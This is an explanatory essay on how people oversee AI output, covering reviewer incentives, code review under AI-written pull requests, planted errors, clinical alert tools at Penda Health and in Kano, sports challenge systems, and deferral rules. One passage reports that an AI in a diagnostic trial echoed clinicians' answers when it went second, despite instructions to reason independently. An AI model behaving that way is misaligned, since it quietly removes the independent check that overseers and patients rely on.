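The AI errs with probability $e$, as before. The reviewer chooses how much effort $x$ to put into a case, which costs them $k(x)$ in time and trouble. More effort raises the catch rate $c(x)$, and with no effort the reviewer just submits the AI's answer. The firm can't see the effort, so it pays an amount $R$ for each correct final answer. The reviewer's expected payoff is

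$$R\,[1 - e(1 - c(x))] - k(x)$$

Effort changes the payment only when the AI is wrong. A little more of it raises expected pay by $R\,e\,c'(x)$ and costs $k'(x)$, where the prime marks the change per extra unit of effort. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, so to get a given level of effort the firm has to set

$$R = \frac{k'(x)}{e\,c'(x)}$$

If the AI makes half as many errors, the firm has to pay twice as much per correct answer for the same effort.

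Suppose a proper check takes 20 cents' worth of the reviewer's effort and catches 40% of errors, while skipping it catches none. If the AI errs on 15% of cases, checking adds a right answer 6% of the time, so the reward for each right answer, $R$, must be at least $3.33 to make checking worth the reviewer's effort. At a 3% error rate, it must be at least $16.67, and at 0.1%, $500. The firm also pays this reward for every answer the AI got right by itself.

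Yin and colleagues prove that if a reviewer cares only about expected money, the expected payment under any scheme that is linear in the number of correct answers must grow at least in proportion to $1/e$, where $e$ is the error rate. This includes paying for correct answers on a random sample of cases. More complicated rules based on accuracy might slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as $e$ approaches zero.

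A firm may therefore reasonably choose not to pay for checking that would be worth its cost. In the example with a 3% error rate, a check prevents an error 1.2% of the time. If the firm could see the effort and pay 20 cents for it directly, checking would be worthwhile whenever an error costs more than $16.67. If it can only pay for correct answers, on top of normal wages, an error has to cost about $1,360 before checking is worth paying for. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an AI-assisted summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three options for firms: limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

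The model leaves out spoiled answers and assumes that payments can't be negative, so the firm can't fine people for mistakes. It also assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, but a doctor who fears harming a patient has other reasons to check. Wharton's summary argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but the model can't establish that claim about people. Agarwal and colleagues found that effort falls when an AI is confident, which fits the theory, though boredom could produce the same result.

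### When AI output outgrows review

Reviewers may also have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the shared version.

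Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
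| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. But reviewers didn't pay less attention to AI-authored code than to other code. Compared with similar-sized pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

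The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next 7 or 14 days. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, because reverts would probably have risen if the extra code had been breaking things right away.

But we can't tell from flat revert rates whether reviewers were still catching errors. The share of changes that go through with a defect is roughly $e(1-c)$, where $e$ is the AI's error rate and $c$ is the share of errors that reviewers catch. That share is 9% if the error rate is 15% and reviewers catch 40% of errors, but also if the error rate is 10% and they catch only 10%. Better AI tools or the new automated reviews could therefore have kept revert rates flat while human reviewers caught far fewer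 errors. A revert also happens only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change, so slow-acting defects and code that is hard to maintain don't show up in the figures. To measure the catch rate, the company would need to know how many errors the code contained before review.

This was one company with unlimited AI tool budgets, and other field data are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a relatively small number of very active people. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions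 on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated rates for each project first, so that the largest didn't dominate, and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review.

### Planting known errors

Deliberately adding some errors is one way to make them less rare. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that they were fake.

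*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students looking for a T among Ls, or for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In the experiment with eye tracking, each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, with feedback after each, raised the share of targets that students found in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms didn't increase significantly.

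The students looked at about as many items as before, but started with those that resembled the target planted most often. In another version, all the planted targets were of one kind, and students got no better at finding the other kind. An organisation that plants only invented citations in AI-drafted briefs might therefore train its reviewers to spot invented citations without making them any better at spotting faulty arguments.

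Epping and colleagues tested a related method on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixes in images with known answers to give labellers feedback, and the researchers varied the share of these that showed cancerous cells. The share among the unlabelled blood cell images was always 20%. When 50% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images, but their errors shifted towards false alarms. The labellers worked without AI answers, so the experiment tested whether the method helps people spot rare cases, not whether it reduces over-reliance on AI.

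*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. This result doesn't show whether inserting test cases would help one person working alone.

Planted errors can also solve the payment problem. Yin and colleagues propose deliberately making the AI's answer wrong in a fixed share of cases and paying reviewers a bonus when they correct it. In the example above, suppose the firm plants errors in 5% of cases. A reviewer who checks properly earns the bonus 2% of the time, so a $10 bonus pays an average of 20 cents per case, which covers the effort of checking. That average is the same however accurate the AI is. But reviewers mustn't be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they could collect the bonus and ignore everything else. The proof that the bonus guarantees effort assumes rational reviewers,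 and the visual-search experiments don't test it because they paid no such bonus.

### Checking fewer cases

A firm could also have people check only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 cases contain 20 of the AI's 30 errors, 10% of the cases a reviewer sees will contain an error instead of 3%, so each check is more likely to be worth the effort.

Experimental evidence from Agarwal and colleagues supports using human judgment selectively. The best policy they found lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people, who also see the AI's prediction. Once the AI handled the confident cases, showing people its prediction on the rest added almost nothing. The drawback is that nobody checks the confident cases, so the AI's errors there are missed.

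Some software projects already seem to choose which changes to review based on risk. Among projects that merge some pull requests without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of AI agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The data don't show whether reviewing bug fixes more often catches more errors.

An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its output people need to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output but 29.6% of the other's.

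### Making checks cheaper

In the payment model, halving the effort of a check halves the payment needed to motivate it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assumes that each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error wastes 10 hours. In its setting, checking everything is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. Halving the lookup time would lower the threshold to 2.25%. The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, which mostly checked either everything or nothing and switched near the break-even point, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave.

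The case for making checks easier for human reviewers still rests mostly on argument. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon suggests redesigned interfaces and AI tools that help people audit other AI output. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) offers some field evidence on GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which comments on pull requests automatically. After projects adopted it, people's pull requests merged faster, but bots also submitted more pull requests, and larger ones. The faster merging could mean that checking became easier or that reviewers did less of it, and the extra bot submissions could use up some of the time saved.

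An easy check must also be able to find the error. The 36 people overseeing the coding agent did run checks, which probably made them more confident.

### Paying for caught errors

If the firm pays a bounty for each error caught instead of paying for each correct answer, it no longer pays for what the AI got right. With the 3% error rate, a proper check catches an error in 1.2% of cases, so the bounty has to be $16.67, but the firm pays only 20 cents per case on average. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty rises to $500 and the average cost stays at 20 cents.

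Most reviewers would rather have a steady income than a small chance of $500, so the firm may need to pay more than the average payout suggests. The firm also has to keep the AI's original answers and find out which changes were right. If it doesn't penalise wrong changes, reviewers have a reason to change answers on a guess, which raises the spoil rate.

In the visual search experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. A bounty may therefore work best together with planted errors, though these experiments did not test that combination on people reviewing AI output.

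### Giving reviewers information the AI lacked

A reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't may catch errors without working any harder. The photographs in the house-price experiment helped people in this way, but that experiment tested AI advice, and participants made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. Applying the result to review where people see the AI's answer first is still an extrapolation.

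Alex Moehring, who has studied how radiologists use AI, makes a similar argument in the Wharton discussion. On average, radiologists with an AI tool did about as well as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. One reason was that they treated the AI's reading as separate evidence when it was often based on the same information as their own. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the person doesn't have, could sometimes help more.

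Under the right conditions, reviewers can catch most errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition. Human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. One likely reason is that a clinician who was in the room can compare the draft with what they remember. The errors were also common, so reviewers had good reason to expect them. But omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper, because the clinician has to notice what is missing from the draft.

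## What happens when a person decides first and the AI comes in afterwards?

Under human-first escalation, a person handles the case first, and the AI comes in only when something triggers a second look. In one version, the AI checks every finished decision and flags any problems it finds. In another, the person asks the AI when in doubt. Someone affected by the decision can also trigger the second look, such as a tennis player who challenges a line call.

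Each trigger misses different errors. An alarm can catch mistakes that the person feels sure about, but only if the AI recognises them. A person who asks for help only when in doubt gets none with the mistakes they feel sure about. A challenge happens only if somebody notices the error and wants it fixed. If a bank wrongly turns down a loan applicant, the applicant may complain, but someone who wrongly gets a loan probably won't.

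### Corrections gained and right answers lost

Suppose the AI raises an alarm whenever it disagrees with the person on a yes/no question. A true alarm is one where the AI is right and the person is wrong, and a false alarm is the reverse. The team gains a right answer each time the person gives way to a true alarm, and loses one each time the person gives way to a false alarm:

$$\text{team accuracy} = A_{human} + ra - ob$$

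Here $A_{human}$ is the person's accuracy alone, $r$ is the share of cases with a true alarm, and $o$ is the share with a false one. The person accepts a share $a$ of the true alarms and a share $b$ of the false ones.

In the invented set of 1,000 cases, the person starts with 800 right answers, and the AI raises 150 true alarms and 100 false ones. If the person changes their answer in response to 90 of the true alarms and 15 of the false ones, the team gets 800 + 90 − 15 = 875 cases right, more than the person alone (800) or the AI alone (850).

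The team's 25-case lead over the AI comes from the disagreements in which the person stood firm. The person was right to do so in 85 cases and wrong in 60.

The alarms don't have to be very accurate to help this person. If a share $p$ of alarms are true, each alarm adds $pa - (1-p)b$ right answers on average. With $a$ at 60% and $b$ at 15%, this is positive when more than one alarm in five is true. But people who see many false alarms may stop reading them, which would lower $a$ too.

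The formula also treats the 800 as fixed, but people may decide differently when they know a machine will check their work, as both the clinicians and the tennis umpires in the studies below did.

### An AI that checks every clinic visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a year's internship and usually works without a doctor at hand. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how Penda and OpenAI tested AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' notes.

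Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the tool sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open the alert or ignore it. Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can still keep the original decision.

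Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a sign of a possible heart defect and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Neither Njeri nor the AI had the diagnosis when the alert appeared. The alert helped because it led her to collect new evidence, which the formula above leaves out.

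The timing of the check mattered a lot. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda loosened that threshold.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the other half, the tool recorded alerts that nobody saw. This let Penda compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate.

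At first the two groups hardly differed. Both left 35–40% of visits in red, so clinicians with the tool were often missing or disregarding its alerts. Penda then told each clinician with the tool how their rate compared with their colleagues', offered personal coaching and appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The share of visits that triggered a red alert to begin with also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes.

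Independent physicians rated 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14 visits. In the month before coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

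A target for unresolved red alerts is risky, because it rewards clinicians for giving way to false alarms as well as true ones. The ratings suggest how often that might matter:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

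Red alerts on treatment were an imperfect sign of worse care. Raters found a clinically meaningful error in about two-thirds of the visits that ended in red and about a third of those that ended in green. For tests, the alert colour was unrelated to the quality of care. Some of the mismatch between alerts and ratings is noise in the ratings, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more than chance would predict.

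### Better notes and patients' health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

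Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to mistake for a drop in the raw failure rate.

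The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a huge effect for a pop-up. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Experts who read 2,000 sets of notes did tend to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the clinician had AI Consult.

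The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and disregarded 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 284 cases. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to alerts the experts had rated safe and appropriate, so the bigger problem was probably that clinicians ignored or only partly followed good advice. This trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, which may be part of the reason.

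But ratings based on notes can be misleading, as *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. There, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

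Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were better by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer needed medications but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

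Three academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients from the written record. They judged that the AI's feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients put the improvement at 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have been better at judging long-term risks such as high blood pressure, or that the examining physicians knew things about the patients that weren't in the notes.

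The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, following a recommendation was about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's plan as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. In the formula's terms, true and false alarms were about equally common and $a$ was barely higher than $b$, so the second look should add almost nothing.

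The physicians' own plans are an imperfect standard, and the health workers knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. Still, this study makes me trust the error reductions at Penda less, because the error ratings there were also based on notes.

### Feedback to peer reviewers

Alarms can also flag poorly explained judgements. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, where researchers reviewed one another's papers. An AI system checked a random half of the 44,831 reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after submitting a review, the reviewer received private suggestions, which they could ignore.

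Reviewers changed 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group. They adopted about 12,000 of nearly 70,000 suggestions. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so we don't know whether lighter revisions were also improvements.

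The feedback did not noticeably change the acceptance rate. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The conference could have made better choices about which papers to accept even at a similar rate, but there is no definitive record of which papers deserved acceptance to check this against.

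The system also pointed out a reviewer's misunderstanding only when it could quote a passage of the paper that proved it, so it rarely pointed any out. This should keep false alarms low, but it means the system doesn't flag many of the errors most likely to lead to a wrong decision.

### Asking when in doubt

Before 2025, Penda's clinicians had to click a button in the first version of AI Consult and choose what they wanted feedback on. According to Korom and colleagues, the clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice, so Penda made the checks automatic.

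In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had the on-request version. They found 118 encounters in which a risk in the clinician's first notes was fully removed, and 115 in which the AI made an actively harmful recommendation. Of those harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes.

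Subtracting one count from the other gives a net gain of 51 encounters, or about 3.5%, but that may be too generous. Clinicians changed 552 notes, and the risk was fully removed in 12.1% of those, or about 67. If only changed notes count as corrections, the gains and losses cancel out. Either way, clinicians failed to catch more than half of the harmful recommendations, which is a bad sign for an arrangement that relies on people to reject false alarms.

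If the AI only helps when asked, it can also correct fewer errors. Suppose that in the 1,000 cases, the person asks in 90 of the 150 where the AI could correct them and in 60 of the 100 where it would mislead them. They don't ask about the other 60 correctable errors because they feel sure of their answers. If they switch to the AI's answer as often as before when they ask, they gain 54 right answers and lose 9. The team gets 845 cases right, slightly fewer than the AI alone.

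### Challenges in baseball and tennis

In baseball, an umpire judges each pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The pitch is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and otherwise a ball. Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball has let players challenge these calls, and a camera system then makes the final call.

According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge, so managers can't study a replay and send instructions. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left gets one more at the start of each extra inning.

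Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) gives these figures for part of the season:

| Who challenged | Challenges | Calls overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 2,296 | 1,363 | 59.4% |
| Batter | 2,064 | 978 | 47.4% |
| Pitcher | 92 | 32 | 34.8% |
| All | 4,452 | 2,373 | 53.3% |

The overall rate has hardly changed since the opening weekend, when players won 54% of 175 challenges, according to TSN's *MLB reveals 54 per cent overturn rate after opening weekend* (2026). Catchers may do best because they watch the pitch arrive from behind the plate. Catchers also contest called balls, while batters contest called strikes, so part of the gap could come from the umpires.

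An overturn rate near 50% does not mean that players are guessing. Let $V$ be the value of overturning the call and $W$ the value of having the challenge available later. A player who thinks the call is wrong with probability $p$ should challenge when

$$pV > (1-p)W$$

If correcting the call is worth as much as keeping the spare challenge, a challenge is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 50%. If the call could decide the game and is worth four times as much as the spare challenge, the threshold falls to 20%. A team that challenged only obvious mistakes would have a high overturn rate but would leave many wrong calls standing.

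The machine's ruling is final, so nobody has to decide whether to defer to it. The gain is the 2,373 overturned calls. A team that fails a challenge loses a later opportunity, but the correct call stands. This assumes that the machine is always right, which the league makes nearly true by definition because the system applies an exact strike zone, 17 inches wide with its top at 53.5% of the player's height.

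Another advantage baseball has over many other settings is that every wrong call hurts one of the two teams, so somebody always has a reason to object. When a tax office undercharges someone, nobody with the power to challenge the mistake has that reason.

Tennis has used the same kind of review for much longer, and its records show how review can change the first decision. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares umpires' calls at tournaments with and without review by Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system.

 

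With review in place, umpires called "in" on 49.0% of the balls analyzed, compared with 42.8% without it. As a result, they made fewer mistakes on balls that landed in and more on balls that landed out.

One plausible reason is that a wrong "out" call is more embarrassing than a wrong "in" call. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, and a successful challenge exposes the error in front of the crowd. After a wrong "in" call, play continues unless a player stops to object. The tournaments did not introduce review at random, so other changes in umpiring could have contributed, but the shift was concentrated near the line, where umpires have the most room to favor one call over the other.

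Counting overturned calls would not show this shift, so an organisation that introduces challenges should also compare people's first decisions before and after the change, including the ones nobody contests.

### Does answering first protect independent judgement?

A common argument for having the person go first is that someone who has already committed to an answer can't just copy the AI's. *Who Goes First?*, the radiology experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, tested this by asking some participants for a provisional answer before they saw the AI's findings.

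Participants who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a provisional answer did not make them take longer.

Committing first seems to make people more stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They keep more of their right answers because $b$ falls, but they also keep more of their mistakes because $a$ falls. The 1,000 cases include 150 true alarms and 100 false ones, so stubbornness lowers the team's score unless $b$ falls at least one and a half times as much as $a$. If both fell by ten percentage points, the team would score 870 instead of 875. If the person were more accurate than the AI, the same drop in both would raise the score.

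Recording the person's first answer also shows how accurate they are alone. If an organisation also records the AI's answer and the final answer, it can work out $a$ and $b$ wherever it later learns the correct answer. Under AI-first review, nobody knows what the person would have decided unaided.

A person's assessment can also influence the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with a customised AI system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The AI went first in one version, and the clinician went first in the other.

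In a trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% when they used traditional resources, according to a listing of the trial. Both orders helped, but a three-point gap in a trial of this size is weak evidence that one order is better than the other.

More worryingly, The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the AI often echoed the clinician when it went second, even though it was told to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output fully overlapped with the clinician's first three diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the sample is small, but the difference is very large.

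An AI that echoes the person raises fewer alarms, including fewer true ones. Suppose the AI drops 60 of its 150 true alarms and 40 of its 100 false ones because it has seen the person's answer. If the person gives way to each kind of alarm at the same rate as before, the gain shrinks from 75 to 45. The obvious remedy is to have the AI answer before it sees the person's conclusion, then compare the two. That is harder for a tool like AI Consult, which has to read the clinician's plan to criticise it.

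### When the AI alone would do better

The usual objection to human-first escalation is that it leaves the weaker judge in charge. Whether that matters depends on how much more accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI errs on only 30 of the 1,000 cases, and the person gets 20 of those right. The AI then raises 190 true alarms and 20 false ones. A person who gives way at the same rates as before gains 114 right answers and loses 3, so the team scores 911, well above the person's 800 but well below the AI's 970. To beat this AI, the person would have to give way to more than 91% of the true alarms while still rejecting 85% of the false ones.

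Baseball is the clearest real example. If the machine's strike zone is the standard, letting the machine call every pitch would also correct the wrong calls that nobody challenges. The league gives up some accuracy by keeping the umpire in charge, so it needs another reason to justify that choice.

Radiologists do no better on average with AI predictions than without them, partly because they give the predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless people stop making such mistakes, the best design gives each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Their experiment tested AI advice, but a radiologist who underweights a prediction would probably underweight an alarm too.

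The objection is weaker in the clinics. In Kano, following every recommendation on tests and prescriptions would not have brought the plans reliably closer to the physicians'. At Penda, the experts' ratings suggest that clinicians should have followed more red alerts, but neither of the studies that compared clinicians with and without the tool measured the AI alone. Measuring that would be hard, because GPT-4o cannot do an examination, such as listening to the boy's heart, and relies on the notes a clinician writes afterwards.

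Human-first escalation also saves no human labour, since the person still handles all 1,000 cases. Mammography programmes that use alarms after a normal reading don't save labour either, and sending disagreements to a second person adds more work.

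## How can an AI system decide which cases to hand to a person?

Deferral saves human labour, unlike human-first escalation, because the AI settles some cases alone and passes only the rest to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation at Facebook, where software filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the others.

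As with any routing, the team beats the AI only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. This is hard to ensure because the rule has to choose those cases before the person has looked at any of them.

### Deferring when the AI is unsure

The simplest rule is for the AI to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold that the developer sets. This is called selective prediction, and its basic trade-off has been known since Chow's work in 1970. With a higher threshold, the AI answers fewer cases but should get a larger share of them right.

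Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and handing a case to someone else costs a fixed amount $d$. If the AI has a chance $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. The system should therefore answer when

$$p \geq 1 - d$$

At a handover cost of 0.1, the AI has to be at least 90% sure to decide a case itself. If it gives a yes/no question a single score between 0 (certainly no) and 1 (certainly yes), there are two cut-offs. The AI decides cases with very low or very high scores and hands those in between to a person.

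Now take the invented set of 1,000 cases and hand the 200 with the lowest AI confidence to the person.

| | Cases | AI would get right | Person would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest AI confidence | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| All others | 800 | 730 | 650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 800 |

The team gets 730 + 150 = 880 cases right, more than either member alone, and the person decides only 200 cases. The person is less accurate on those 200 (75%) than usual (80%), because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The team still gains because the AI's accuracy on them drops much further, to 60%. The other 800 cases still contain 70 AI errors that nobody checks.

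### Why low confidence is not enough

Using a fixed penalty for each handover assumes that the person is equally reliable on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of an AI that looks for melanoma but is bad at recognising the kind without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those patients to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this kind, the AI should answer despite its low confidence.

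The right rule compares the two members on the case at hand. It defers when the person's chance of being right, less the cost of asking, exceeds the AI's:

$$p_{human}(x) - d > p_{AI}(x)$$

Here $x$ is all the information the rule has about the case. On the 200 deferred cases, the person is on average 15 percentage points more accurate than the AI, so handing them over is worthwhile if a human decision costs less than 15% of the cost of an error.

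A confidence threshold doesn't account for the person's accuracy, so a rule that did could do better with the same 200 decisions. Suppose 50 of the deferred cases are blurred images, of which the AI gets 25 right and the person only 20. Leaving these with the AI raises the team's score to 885. Suppose also that the AI is fairly confident on 50 of the cases it kept and gets 42 right, but the person would get 48. Sending those to the person in place of the blurred images brings the score to 891.

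Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tried this comparison in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, using photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these to look for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. The AI and the doctors judged whether each patient needed a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and the study used a separate grade, which doctors had agreed on after discussion, as the correct answer.

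Raghu and colleagues trained two extra neural networks. One predicted whether the AI would make an error on a photograph. The other predicted whether doctors would disagree about the photograph, as a stand-in for human error. The researchers subtracted the predicted AI error from the predicted human error to get a triage score, and gave the AI the photographs with the highest scores.

The doctors alone made errors on roughly 5.5% of photographs and the AI alone on 4%. With triage, the error rate was roughly 3.5%, even though the doctors were more likely than the AI to be right on only about 5% of the photographs. Choosing cases by the AI's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the AI, but by less. Sorting the photographs by the true difference in error, which a real system can't know, did much better than either method, so better predictions could reduce errors much further.

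Some of this improvement came from pooling several opinions, which reduces error even without routing. The doctors' total effort stayed the same, so each photograph sent to them received several grades. An organisation that used deferral to cut its doctors' hours should expect a smaller gain.

The triage score also picked out a set of photographs, 44% of the total, on which the AI made no errors. Raghu and colleagues point out that this makes some automation attractive even to a hospital that considers an AI error far worse than a human one.

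### Calibration and discrimination

These rules all depend on the AI's confidence, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. For example, a calibrated AI is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

An AI can have either without the other. If the AI in the example reported 85% confidence on all 1,000 cases, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 850 right. But the score would be useless for choosing which cases to defer, because it would be the same for every case.

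Now suppose the AI reports 99% confidence on the 800 easier cases and 95% on the 200 harder ones. Its true accuracy is about 91% on the first group and 60% on the second, so it is badly overconfident. But a rule that sends the 200 cases with the lowest confidence to the person still picks the same cases and scores 880, because it depends only on how the cases rank by confidence.

The overconfidence becomes a problem when a rule compares the AI's confidence with the person's accuracy. On the harder cases, the person is right 75% of the time but the AI's confidence is 95%, so the rule never hands a case to the person and the team stays at 850.

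Poor calibration is the easier of the two to fix. A developer can check the AI's accuracy at each confidence level on cases with known answers, then replace the stated confidence with the measured accuracy. Here, 95% would become 60%. The correction doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so it can't help an AI that is as confident in its errors as in its right answers.

We can measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. A useless score gives 50% and a perfect one 100%. The two-level score in the example gives about 70%, which was enough to gain 30 cases.

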